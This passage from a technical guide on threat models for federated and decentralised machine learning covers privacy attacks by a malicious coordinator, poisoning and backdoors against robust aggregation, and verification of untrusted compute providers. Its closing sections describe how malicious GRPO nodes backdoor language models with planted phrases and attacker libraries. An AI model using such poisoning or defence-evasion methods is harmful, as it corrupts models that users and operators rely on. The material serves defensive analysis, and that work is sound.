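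The authority that certifies the keys has to be independent of the coordinator. In the keyboard example, a certificate service run by the keyboard's maker would protect users from an outsider who broke into the training server, but not from the maker. The authority also has to limit how many identities one party can obtain. A certificate shows that a key belongs to a registered phone, but that phone may be a fake controlled by the coordinator, in which case it counts towards c. Eight fake phones among 20 participants would exceed the limit for t = 14. A malicious coordinator can put all eight in the same round as its victim because it selects the participants. If participants were selected at random from 100 million phones, all eight would almost never be in the same round. A bound on the share of corrupted phones in the whole population therefore does little to limit c unless participants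 can verify that the selection was random.

### Altering the model

Secure aggregation limits what the coordinator learns from a given set of updates. But participants compute those updates from the model the coordinator sends, and a coordinator that alters the model can make the updates far more revealing.

Fowl and colleagues add a small layer at the front of the model. All its rows measure the same property of a record, such as the average brightness of an image, but each row has a different bias, so it switches on at a different level. The records (3, 5) and (1, 9) have averages of 4 and 5. A row that switches on above 3.5 responds to both and returns the gradients (0.8, 2.8) and 0.4, as before. A row that switches on above 4.5 responds only to the second record and returns (0.2, 1.8) and 0.2. Subtracting the second pair from the first leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing (0.6, 1.0)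 by 0.2 gives the first record, (3, 5). The method recovers every record whose measured value is the only one between two neighbouring levels.

They calculate that 156 rows are enough to recover, on average, more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. The attacker needs to know roughly how brightness is distributed, which it can estimate from a small sample of similar images. Secure aggregation affects this attack as a larger batch would, so the attacker needs more rows. It also hides which participant a recovered image came from.

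Boenisch and colleagues avoid adding a layer, which a participant might notice, by rescaling the existing weights so that each row tends to respond to only one record in the batch. With batches of 100, they recovered without error more than half of the images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and more than 65 per cent of a set of film reviews. The attacker needs about one batch of similar data and must see the individual updates. To make the attack harder to notice, it can send the altered weights to only a few participants in a few rounds and train normally the rest of the time.

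Secure aggregation is meant to hide individual updates from this attacker, but Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, show how the coordinator can still obtain a target's update. It sends the proper model to the target and a disabled one to everyone else. The disabled model's weights and biases keep every ReLU off, so its gradient is zero for any data. If participants 1 and 2 in the toy round receive the disabled model, they each contribute 0, and the sum is participant 3's contribution, 0.18. The attack needs no colluders and works with any number of participants.

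Pasquini and colleagues adopted the same threat model under which Bonawitz's protocol was proved secure, and the proof remains correct. The trusted party imagined in the proof would also have returned 0 + 0 + 0.18. The proof takes the honest participants' inputs as fixed, but in federated learning the coordinator influences those inputs through the model. The proof therefore supports listing "malicious coordinator" as in scope for the addition, but not for the training.

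Participants who receive a disabled model can detect it, because honest training almost never produces a gradient that is zero everywhere. A second attack by Pasquini and colleagues is much less conspicuous. The coordinator trains the target's copy of the model so that two of its parameters get a non-zero gradient only if the batch contains a particular record. In everybody else's copy, it switches off only those two parameters. The sum then shows whether the target holds the record. In tests on three sets of images, the attack never missed a record that was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99 per cent for batches of up to 128 and above 96 per cent in the worst configuration. The errors were false alarms, often caused by similar images, so they could also reveal something about the target's data.

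An attacker who reconstructs records also has to know which reconstructions are real. A person can usually recognise a garbled photograph, but a false row in a table of incomes may look as plausible as a true one. Diana and colleagues solve this with an attack that verifies its own results. Like Fowl's method, it uses rows that switch on at different levels to cut the data into slices. In the next round, it changes the weights of the model's last layer at random and cuts each slice again. The gradient from a piece with one record always points in the direction of that record, while the gradient from a piece with several is a mixture that changes with the weights. If the coordinator can rebuild the old slice's gradient by scaling and adding those of the new pieces, it can conclude that each non-empty piece contains a single record.

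In a test on income records from a US census survey, the attack recovered all 2,048 records of one participant in 11 rounds and certified them by round 12. The best earlier attack of this kind needed 20 rounds, even with information about the spacing of the records that a real attacker would lack. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones. The new attack needs only the range of each feature, with no sample of similar data and no change to the model's structure.

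Its other assumptions narrow the threat considerably. The test used a small fully connected network, and the participant trained on its entire dataset in every round and applied whatever parameters it received. An institution that trains on the same table each round fits this description well, but a phone with changing data fits it less well, especially if its software limits how often it takes part. Diana and colleagues leave tests against privacy defences to future work, so the result is not evidence about systems that use them.

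### Defences and the assumptions they add

Attacks with inconsistent models fail if participants can check that everyone received the same model, as the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) recommends. Pasquini and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, each participant signs a short digest of its model, the coordinator relays the digests, and participants stop if any two differ. This usually takes an additional round of messages. In the second, participants generate the pairwise masks from both the shared seed and the model received. If participant 3 received a different model from the other two, its masks would no longer cancel theirs, and the coordinator would see a random number. Both methods rely on certified keys and require everybody to train on the same version of the model. Participants in asynchronous training legitimately hold different versions,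 and Pasquini and colleagues consider an efficient solution for that case an open problem.

A harmful model can pass a consistency check, which only verifies that all participants received the same model. A coordinator that sends Fowl's extra layer to every participant passes the check and may still extract individual records from the sum. To prevent this, participants would have to inspect the model itself, and Boenisch's rescaled weights show that a malicious model can be hard to recognise.

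Noise that participants add to their own updates protects them whatever model the coordinator sends. They cannot rely on the coordinator to add the noise, because a malicious one can skip it. In local differential privacy, each participant adds enough noise to protect its own update, so it has to trust only its own software. This makes the result less accurate, because with n participants the noise in the sum is √n times as large as if a trusted coordinator had added it once, or about 32 times as large for 1,000 participants.

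Participants can each add only a fraction of the noise if they use secure aggregation to hide everything except the sum. They then need a limit on the number of colluders, who can leave out their share. If 20 participants are each supposed to add one twentieth of the required variance and seven add none, 65 per cent of it remains. With t = 14, the sum may contain as few as seven honest updates, so each participant should add one seventh of the required variance. Switching off the other participants' models does not weaken the mathematical privacy bound, which already allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data. But as Pasquini and colleagues point out, the result then depends only on the target's data, so the coordinator knows that anything it learns is about the target.

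The coordinator can also combine updates without reading them. In *BlindFL* (Gronberg, Saebo and colleagues, 2025), participants encrypt parts of their models with homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to compute on encrypted numbers. The coordinator averages the encrypted parts, and only participants can decrypt the result. This requires a separate key distributor, which creates new keys for each round and gives every participant the same private key. A coordinator that colludes with the distributor, or with a single participant, could therefore decrypt everyone's contributions. BlindFL resists collusion much less well than secure aggregation with t = 14, which tolerates seven colluders out of 20.

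A different approach is to restrict what program the coordinator can run. The operator places the aggregation code in a trusted execution environment, and the hardware signs an attestation, a report of which code is running and on what kind of chip. A participant's device checks the report before it encrypts its update with a key that only the attested code can use. The operator also publishes every approved version of the code in a public log, so outsiders can examine the code that received the data. Google's confidential federated computations follow this design. The attested code could send everyone the same model and add the noise for differential privacy once, after summing, which avoids the accuracy lost when each device adds its own noise. Since the code adds the full amount itself, the protection would not depend on how many of the other participants were fake.

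With this design, participants trust the chip's manufacturer, which holds the keys behind the attestations, and the hardware's isolation, which people with physical access to the machine have attacked. The log helps only if everyone sees the same entries and a competent outsider reads the code. Attestation identifies a program without showing that it is correct, so a logged program that fails to add noise would pass every check on the device. The operator still controls the machine and its network connection, so it can stop a round or exclude chosen participants. A threat model that relies on attestation should put both attacks out of scope or name another defense against them.

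## Deciding how many participants may be compromised

Compromised participants can ruin a model even if the coordinator is honest. Defences against them either fail beyond a certain number of compromised participants or allow more damage as the number grows, so a threat model has to state a number. A reasonable estimate depends on what an attacker must do to control each participant and what that costs.

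### Poisoned data and forged updates

An attacker who poisons data changes the examples a participant trains on but not the training program. In label flipping, with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, the attacker might relabel every example of class y as 9 − y, so that pictures of a 3 are labeled 6. In model poisoning, the attacker also controls the program and can forge updates containing any numbers. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with the function max(x, y). Its slope with respect to x is 0 or 1 whatever the data, so an attacker who only poisons data cannot produce a slope of 50, but one who forges updates can write 50 into the update directly.

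Some attacks fall between these two. Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024), in *BadSampler*, describe an attacker who uses only real, correctly labelled data but chooses which examples the program trains on. Training normally draws examples at random, and coordinators seldom check this. The attacker picks examples on which the model does badly, so that the model learns them at the expense of what it knew before. Liu and colleagues report an 8.98 per cent drop in accuracy, compared with the baselines, under FLTrust, a defence that weights updates by a trust score. The attacker must replace the part of the program that draws the examples but needs only read access to the data. A threat model that lists only "false data" and "false updates" would miss this case. It is safer to describe attackers by whether they can alter the data, the program or both.

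### Fake accounts and hijacked devices

An attacker can also create participants. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares fake participants, which have no real data, with hijacked real ones. It assumes that a device in a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) costs $1 and that only one device in 100 runs the target application, so a participant with real data costs $100 and a fake one costs $1. In the paper's hybrid attack, the attacker hijacks a few real participants, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to the fake participants.

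They tested these attacks on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 1,000 participants. The coordinator took the median of the updates for each parameter. With attackers making up 20 per cent of all participants, the results were:

| Real participants hijacked | Fake participants added | Cost | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.29% |
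| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.71% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.49% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Fake participants given data from one real participant were almost as harmful as 200 hijacked devices, at about an eightieth of the cost. The gap between purely fake and hijacked participants was narrower when attackers made up 10 per cent of participants. In that case, 112 fakes ($112) left accuracy at 49.04 per cent and 100 hijacked devices ($10,000) left it at 33.10 per cent, while random guessing would score 10 per cent. The prices are assumptions, but the comparison shows that limiting the assumed number of compromised participants based on the cost of hijacking phones is useless if the service lets anyone register new devices.

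Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already keep out fake accounts, and argue that a provider facing millions of them should fix its attestation before deploying federated learning. Anyone who uses their estimates should check that the system does keep out fake accounts.

### Krum

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* proves that any fixed weighted sum, including plain averaging, fails against a single forger. In the toy round from the first section, the second and third participants together contribute 0.12. The first participant has a weight of 0.1. If it knows the others' contribution and wants a total change of −1, it sends (−1 − 0.12) / 0.1 = −11.2.

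The same paper proposes Krum, a robust aggregation rule. Suppose there are n updates and the designer allows for f bad ones. Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, then adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the rest.

Suppose seven participants, two of them compromised, each send a single number as their update. The honest participants send 1, 3, 4, 4 and 8, which average 4. One attacker sends 100, and the other sends 20, the average of all seven. A simpler rule than Krum would pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but that would select 20, because the average always minimises this total. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to only its three nearest updates. The 20 scores 144 + 256 + 256 = 656, while the 3 scores 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, the lowest of the seven, so Krum returns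 3.

The proof for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number that may be compromised. Up to f of an update's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours may come from attackers, and the condition ensures that at least one is honest. Krum can therefore tolerate up to 23 attackers among 50 participants, three among ten and none among four.

The proof also requires the honest gradients to be close together relative to the length of the true gradient. By the paper's formula, with 50 participants and f = 10, the true gradient must be about 20 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest participant's estimate. With f = 23, it must be about 120 times as long. Participants can reduce the spread by using larger batches, but a batch 100 times as large reduces it only tenfold. The true gradient also shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best parameters,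 so a run that meets the condition at the start may not meet it later.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a variant of Krum that works when the number of compromised participants, f, is less than half the total, n. Its error bound, measured against the spread of the honest updates, includes the factor 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 50 participants, this factor is 8 for 10 attackers and 78 for 24, so the guarantee is far weaker when f is close to n/2.

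Krum can also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues, 1,000 participants with differing data trained a model on CIFAR10. Plain averaging reached 86.6 per cent accuracy and Krum 46.9 per cent, because Krum keeps one participant's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum, which picks several updates by the same method and averages them, reached 86.2 per cent.

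### Norm bounding

In norm bounding, the coordinator accepts every update but limits its length, or norm. If an update D_k is longer than a cap B, the coordinator multiplies it by B/‖D_k‖, which reduces its length to B. It then averages as usual. With equal weights, each participant adds a vector of length at most B/n to the average. Compared with sending zeros, f attackers can therefore shift the average by at most

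fB/n

In the keyboard example, a single bad phone among 5,000 can shift the model by at most B/5,000. The criminal group would send about a thousand bad updates during the run. If those updates all pointed the same way and honest updates did not pull the model back, the total shift could reach 0.2B.

The bound depends on equal weights. The usual average weights each participant by the number of examples it claims to hold, and the coordinator cannot see the data to check. If the first participant in the toy round claims 9,100 examples instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91. The coordinator can prevent this by using equal weights or by limiting the number of examples it counts for any participant.

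Norm bounding also takes much less computation than Krum. For a round of 5,000 updates, the coordinator measures 5,000 lengths with norm bounding, but must compute the distances between about 12.5 million pairs with Krum. Krum also requires the coordinator to see individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

Mozaffari and colleagues tested two values of the cap B on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with hijacked devices making up 30 per cent of participants. The attack lowered accuracy by 34.58 points with a cap of 2.0 and by 29.92 points with a cap of 0.5. Both losses are large, so bounding how far the average moves does not bound the harm. A very small cap would also shorten honest updates and could slow training.

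### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Krum and similar rules rely on harmful updates being far from honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) shows that an attacker can do a lot of damage without sending outliers. Honest updates differ because participants train on different examples, and the attacker keeps its shift small enough to fall within this variation.

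In the worked example by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers, and the rule averages the values closest to the median of each parameter. To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of 26, so it wants two honest workers to send values beyond its own. They therefore use 48 out of 50, or 96 per cent. In a normal distribution, 96 per cent of values lie below the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, so all 24 corrupted workers send that value for every parameter. This slightly overstates how far the attacker can shift the values, because on average only about one of the 26 honest workers would send a value beyond that point. To expect two, the attacker would have to reduce the shift to about 1.4 standard deviations.

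Krum's proof doesn't cover 24 attackers among 50, but the same idea works against Krum with fewer attackers. Suppose honest updates vary independently in each of d parameters with standard deviation σ. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ². A malicious update that differs from the honest mean by zσ in every parameter has a squared distance of about (1 + z²)dσ² from an honest one. If z is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum tends to pick it. With a million parameters and z = 0.5, the malicious update is still 500σ from the honest mean. Krum adopts a single update, so only one worker needs to send the malicious one.

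The attacker that Baruch and colleagues describe does not need access to other workers' data. When all workers draw their examples from the same source, the attacker can estimate the mean and spread from the machines it controls. They report that corrupting 20 per cent of workers was enough to reduce a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 50 per cent. With the same share, the attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to inputs the attacker chooses, without lowering accuracy on normal inputs.

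*Fall of Empires* (2019) describes an attack that reverses the direction of training. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1. An honest worker sent that value, but it moves the model the wrong way. To attack Krum, all the attackers send the same vector, a small multiple of the honest average with its sign reversed. In the worst case the paper considers, with f attackers among 2f + 3 workers, Krum scores each update by its distance to its f + 1 nearest neighbours. A malicious update has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero, so only two honest neighbours add to its score.

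Given these results, passing a test against random noise or huge updates is little evidence that a rule resists a deliberate attacker. The threat model should assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule, and the designers should test the rule against attacks built to defeat it. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a general method for building such attacks. The attacker first trains the model to do worse on ordinary data, which gives a harmful direction for the update. It then runs a copy of the coordinator's rule and tries different update lengths to find the one that moves the result furthest from the honest average. For Multi-Krum, it looks for the largest length at which the rule still selects all the malicious updates.

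Under such attacks, the more elaborate rules lost much of their apparent advantage. With 10 per cent of participants compromised, trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, lost more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding did. A system that passes current tests may also still fail against new attacks, and *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) calls the field an "arms race". A threat model should therefore list the attacks that the designers tried, with dates.

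### The dispute over realistic shares

In 2021, Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that most of this research assumed far too many attackers. The studies they reviewed of attacks that lower general accuracy typically assumed that attackers controlled 20 to 50 per cent of 50 to 100 participants, all of whom took part in every round. For phones, they argued for assuming that at most 0.1 per cent are compromised if the attacker poisons data, and 0.01 per cent if it forges updates. They based these limits on surveys and discussions among experts, not on measurements of how many phones attackers control. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew about real systems but also had an interest in the answer.

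They consider only two threat models practical for phones. One attacker poisons the data on its devices once, before training, and never sees the model. The other breaks into devices, reads the current model whenever the coordinator selects one of those devices, and forges updates throughout training. The two models are best described in words because the paper's text and table number them differently.

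Their main argument is about cost. They put the price of a cheap phone at about $25. The attacker must also gain full control of each phone and evade malware scanners, and may need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. People with that much access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud. For a keyboard with a billion installations, compromising 25 per cent would take 250 million phones, or $6.25 billion at $25 each, which is more than six times the budget of RAND's highest grade of attacker. The limit of 0.01 per cent means 100,000 phones and $2.5 million, which an OC4 attacker could afford.

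This argument supports a limit on the number of phones better than a limit on their share. The keyboard group's 20,000 phones are 0.02 per cent of the population, twice the proposed limit for forged updates. At $25 each, they would cost $500,000, half the group's budget. If the app had only a million users, the same money would buy about 2 per cent of the participants. A designer should therefore start from an attacker's budget and the number of users rather than copy the percentage.

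Shejwalkar and colleagues add that an attacker who controls a double-digit percentage of participants is more likely to be an insider at the app's maker, who could probably control the server too. Such an attacker belongs in the record for a malicious coordinator, and robust aggregation doesn't help because the attacker can switch it off. The argument is weaker for outside software suppliers, because a company whose code library runs inside the app could reach most phones without access to the training server.

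Their experiments give mixed support to the claim that plain averaging is safe. The paper's introduction reports these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Forged updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

A loss of ten points on FEMNIST is hard to reconcile with the description "highly robust". A later section gives different losses for the same dataset, about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for forged updates. The CIFAR10 test had 1,000 participants, and 0.01 per cent of 1,000 is a tenth of a participant, so the meaning of the last column is unclear for that test. The paper's score for each run is the highest accuracy reached in any round, so an attack that ruins the model late in training appears mild. This is fair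 only if the operator tests the model every round and keeps the best version.

The evidence for simple defences is stronger. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, every attack reduced accuracy by less than one point at the proposed limits, and usually by less than one point even with 1 per cent of participants compromised. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of participants forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm bounding and did not fall with the other two rules.

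Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates impractical in groups of banks or hospitals, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software. A percentage can also mislead here, because in a group of ten the smallest possible compromised share above zero is 10 per cent, or one member.

### From the population to the round

In Krum and in fB/n, f is the number of attackers in a single round, while an estimate based on cost gives the number in the whole population. If a share p of the population is compromised and the coordinator selects n participants at random, a round contains np attackers on average. The chance that it contains at least one is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

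| Setting | Selected per round | Share compromised | Average attackers per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST test, forged updates | 50 | 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Large phone system, same share | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Keyboard group | 5,000 | 0.02% | 1 | 63% |
| Large phone system, poisoned data | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 99% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues say plain averaging is resilient because in many rounds the coordinator selects no attacker. That explanation fits their tests, which selected 25 or 50 participants per round, but they also say that real systems may select up to 5,000. At that size, even with their limit of 0.01 per cent of participants compromised, more than a third of rounds would include forged updates, and a single forged update is enough to destroy the model under plain averaging. They acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen this attack.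 A large phone system therefore needs at least norm bounding, even if its designers accept the 0.01 per cent limit.

The number of compromised participants selected varies from round to round, so the designer also has to choose a margin. If 0.1 per cent of participants are compromised and each round selects 5,000, a round contains five compromised participants on average, and the chance that any of 1,000 rounds contains more than 20 is below one in 10,000. A guarantee could then use f = 20, which gives a shift of at most 0.004B per round, and include that chance in its failure probability d.

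This calculation assumes that an attacker's phones are no more likely than others to be selected. Coordinators often select only phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi, and an attacker can keep its phones in that state all day. If honest phones qualify a tenth of the time, the keyboard group's share of the eligible phones is about 0.2 per cent, and an average round contains ten of its phones instead of one.

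Selection is also central to *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which simulated 100 participants, between 1 and 10 per cent of them malicious, and selected ten per round. The tests used six datasets of images, text and tables, with plain averaging and no defence. In the "practical" setting, participants had differing data, slower devices and unreliable connections, while the "ideal" setting had none of these. The paper measured how often each backdoor worked over the last tenth of the training rounds, instead of only at the end.

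In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many datasets. In the practical setting, the results depended heavily on the attack and the data. On hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others were much weaker. On shopping records, one attack succeeded when attackers made up a particular share of the participants, but it ruined the model's normal accuracy, so an operator would have noticed. Several attacks remained strong on photographs, film reviews and news articles. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier tests overstated the risk but that backdoors remain a real threat. They publish no results for attacks on general accuracy. Their two settings differ in the participants' data, devices and connections, so the comparison cannot show how much random selection weakens an attack.

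They argue the point about selection with two calculations, and both mislead. According to the first, an attacker must compromise 71 of the 100 participants to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four of the ten places in a round. That is correct if the coordinator can select the same participant twice, but without repeats 69 are enough. More importantly, few attackers need 99 per cent certainty in every round. Four attackers among ten are one more than Krum's condition allows, and someone who controls only ten of the 100 participants gets four or more places in about 0.8 per cent of rounds. Over the 500 rounds that Chen and colleagues used for text and tables, the chance that this happens at least once is about 98 per cent.

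The second calculation concerns an attack that lasts five consecutive rounds. Each participant has a 10 per cent chance of selection in a round, so they put the probability at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and call it "almost impossible". That is the probability that one particular participant is selected five times in a row. An attacker who controls ten participants needs the coordinator to select at least one of them in each round, which has a 67 per cent chance. The chance of this happening in five given consecutive rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13 per cent. Over 500 rounds, at least one such streak is practically certain.

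Papers also differ in what they mean by "practical". Chen and colleagues apply the word to shares of 1 to 10 per cent, and Liu and colleagues describe up to 10 per cent as a production setting. Both ranges extend far above the 2021 limits. A threat model should state the share of compromised participants it assumes and the reasons for that figure.

### Backdoors, faults and the worst case

The 2021 results cover only attacks that lower accuracy in general, which Shejwalkar and colleagues chose because they affect every user and can go unnoticed for a long time. The keyboard group wants a backdoor instead, which can need far fewer attackers. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite work in which a single attacker made a model misclassify a chosen example every time under plain averaging. They also note that label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it barely affects general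 accuracy. Krum does not reliably stop such attacks either. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one malicious participant among ten, a share well within Krum's condition, had its update chosen in 26 of 40 rounds and achieved its goal while the model still performed well otherwise. The limits of 0.1 and 0.01 per cent may still be good estimates of how many phones an attacker can control, but the accuracy results do not show that a system is safe from backdoors at those shares.

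Research that assumes 20 to 50 per cent of participants are compromised is also useful. Shejwalkar and colleagues recognise that it aims to analyse the worst case, but object to applying its conclusions to production systems. A proof that holds for any f below n/2 does not depend on the price of a phone or on how well the service keeps out fake accounts. Estimates based on cost can quickly go out of date, for instance when someone finds a flaw that lets an attacker compromise millions of phones at once.

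Faults are another reason to consider large shares of compromised participants. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* mentions stalled processes and biased data as causes. A bad app release could make a third of all phones send nonsense on the same day, and the cost of running a botnet does not affect that risk. A designer who sets the limit for attackers at 0.01 per cent should therefore set a separate, much higher limit for faults. Tests for faults can use random, stale or oversized updates, since a broken phone does not adapt its errors to the aggregation rule.

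## Deciding what to assume when strangers supply the computers

Some projects choose the data and the training program but train their models over the internet on machines that belong to volunteers or paid strangers. A machine's owner may skip the work and send back an invented result, charge for the full job while running an approximation that takes less computation, or sabotage the run. Designers should state which of these their threat model covers, because a check that makes it unprofitable to skip work may not deter a saboteur.

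### Providers that cheat only if it pays

A rational adversary departs from the protocol only if it expects to profit. It is weaker than a malicious adversary, which may accept a loss. An operator who assumes that adversaries are rational can therefore rely on payments and penalties without checking every result.

Suppose a job pays $10 and honest work costs the provider $8, for a profit of $2. A fake result costs $1 to produce. The operator checks a random share q of all results, and a provider caught cheating loses both the payment and a deposit of S dollars. The expected profit from cheating is

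(1 − q) × 10 − q × S − 1

Cheating earns less than the $2 from honest work when q × (10 + S) is more than 7, where q is the chance of catching a fake result and S is the deposit in dollars. Without a deposit, the operator has to check over 70 per cent of results. If it checks only 5 per cent, the deposit must exceed $130. At $150, cheating earns $1 per job on average. If the operator still checks 5 per cent but misses half of the fakes it checks, the deposit must exceed $270.

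*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reinforcement-learning run on computers around the world, uses the same reasoning. Validators can check a random sample of the batches that providers return, paying for valid batches and penalising invalid ones. Providers do not know which batches the validators will check, so they have a reason to do all the work honestly.

The calculation changes if someone outside the system rewards the cheating. With 5 per cent of results checked, the deposit would have to exceed $19,000 to deter a competitor who gains $1,000 from each corrupted result that escapes a check. A saboteur may also need only one success, and the first attempt gets through 95 per cent of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for pipeline training because some attacks do their damage within a few steps. A threat model that covers only rational adversaries should therefore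 include the deposit, the checking rate and the largest outside gain it assumes.

### Recomputation and dispute

The operator may lack the computing power to repeat a job itself, but it can detect a false result by having someone else repeat it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the same job to two or more providers and uses a referee to settle disagreements. The referee, which can be the client, needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

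Suppose two providers disagree after 8,000 training steps. Each sends the referee hashes (short digests) of its model at 20 evenly spaced points. The referee finds the first point where the hashes differ, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps. Both providers rerun those steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and another round identifies a single step. The reruns add about 5 per cent to the original work. The providers then send hashes for every operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and, if necessary, recomputes only that one.

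The referee accepts the correct result if at least one provider is honest, whereas a vote would need an honest majority. If all the providers are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result, and no dispute arises if they agree on the same one. When a quarter of all providers are dishonest and the client picks three at random, all three are dishonest in about 1.6 per cent of jobs. Arun and colleagues warn that providers might collude or suffer related faults, for example because they use the same data centre. The risk would then be higher.

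Honest providers must also produce results identical to the last bit. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 from 1,000 + 4 + 4 if it adds from left to right, but 1,010 if it adds the two 4s first. Different chips use different orders, so Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that fixes the order. With RepOps, training a billion-parameter model took 67 per cent longer on a 40-gigabyte A100 and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4, both of which are GPUs, the type of chip used for most training. Two providers running RepOps therefore use about 3.3 times the computing time of one ordinary run on the A100, and 9.5 times on the T4. Cryptographic proofs of correct execution need no second provider, but Arun and colleagues estimate that they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as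 the program itself.

RepOps supports only one GPU per provider, which rules out most large training runs. Arun and colleagues also leave open how to pay providers for repeating work and taking part in disputes. The guarantee covers correct execution of the client's program, so a program that trains on poisoned data passes verification if it is run correctly. The guarantee does not cover privacy, since every provider needs the data and the model to do the job.

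### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a scheme that needs only one provider. During training, the provider saves intermediate models and the data points used to get from each one to the next. A verifier reruns some of the training between saved models, typically the stretches that changed the model's parameters most. The scheme requires an honest verifier but tolerates a dishonest provider, as long as forging a record takes at least as much work as training the model.

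Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed that forging can take much less work. Their attacker starts from the intermediate models it wants to claim and adjusts a data point until a training step on it appears to produce the next model, which yields a record that passes verification. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found systemic vulnerabilities that researchers cannot fully address without a better understanding of optimisation. The 2024 review also describes a proposed remedy that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data and tests whether the model has memorised its training examples. Its designers tested it only against single attacks, not combinations.

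Arun and colleagues conclude that such schemes may suit only low-value tasks. The schemes could still expose faults and careless cheating, but designers should not rely on them against a provider willing to forge a record.

### Checking and poisoning generated answers

In reinforcement learning, the operator can have outside providers generate the answers to prompts. *TOPLOC* (2025) presents a way to check their work, which INTELLECT-2 uses. While generating an answer, the provider records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. A verifier then recomputes those values for the same answer and compares them with the fingerprint. The check tolerates small rounding differences, so providers can use different chips without a library like RepOps. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision and raised no false alarms. According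 to the INTELLECT-2 report, verification can be up to 100 times faster than generation.

The check works only if the verifiers are honest, and it does not cover the machines that update the model. A matching fingerprint also does not prove that the model chose the words, because a provider could write an answer itself and run it through the correct model. INTELLECT-2 has separate checks on how providers sampled their answers and on the data they return.

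*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) shows how much harm a provider can do with answers it wrote itself. It studies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model generates several answers to each prompt and a simple rule scores them, usually 1 for a correct final answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four nodes each supply three answers to a prompt, and only the malicious node's three are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73. Training then makes every word in those answers more likely, including words unrelated to the solution.

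The attacker therefore submits correct answers with something harmful added. In the experiments, one of four nodes was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Within about 40 training steps, the honest models were adding the planted phrase "All hail to the thief" to almost every answer. Another attack got them to answer that 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90 per cent of the tested cases, and a third got them to import the attacker's software library in more than half of their programs. The arithmetic attack works only if nodes choose their own prompts, because the attacker needs questions in which that sum comes up naturally.

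Blagoev and colleagues propose two defences. One checks how likely the model was to produce each answer, which works mainly when all nodes hold the same model. The other uses a language model to judge the answers. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long but correct. Stopping that attack would require a limit on length. An operator who adopts either defence must also trust whoever runs it.

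*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to the poisoning of human preference data, because GRPO uses no such data. The paper assumes central training and a trusted compute provider, which places the attack by Blagoev and colleagues outside its threat model. It states this exclusion clearly and gives a reason, but the exclusion means an operator who uses strangers' computers cannot rely on the paper's conclusion about GRPO.

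### Monitoring a pipeline with SENTINEL

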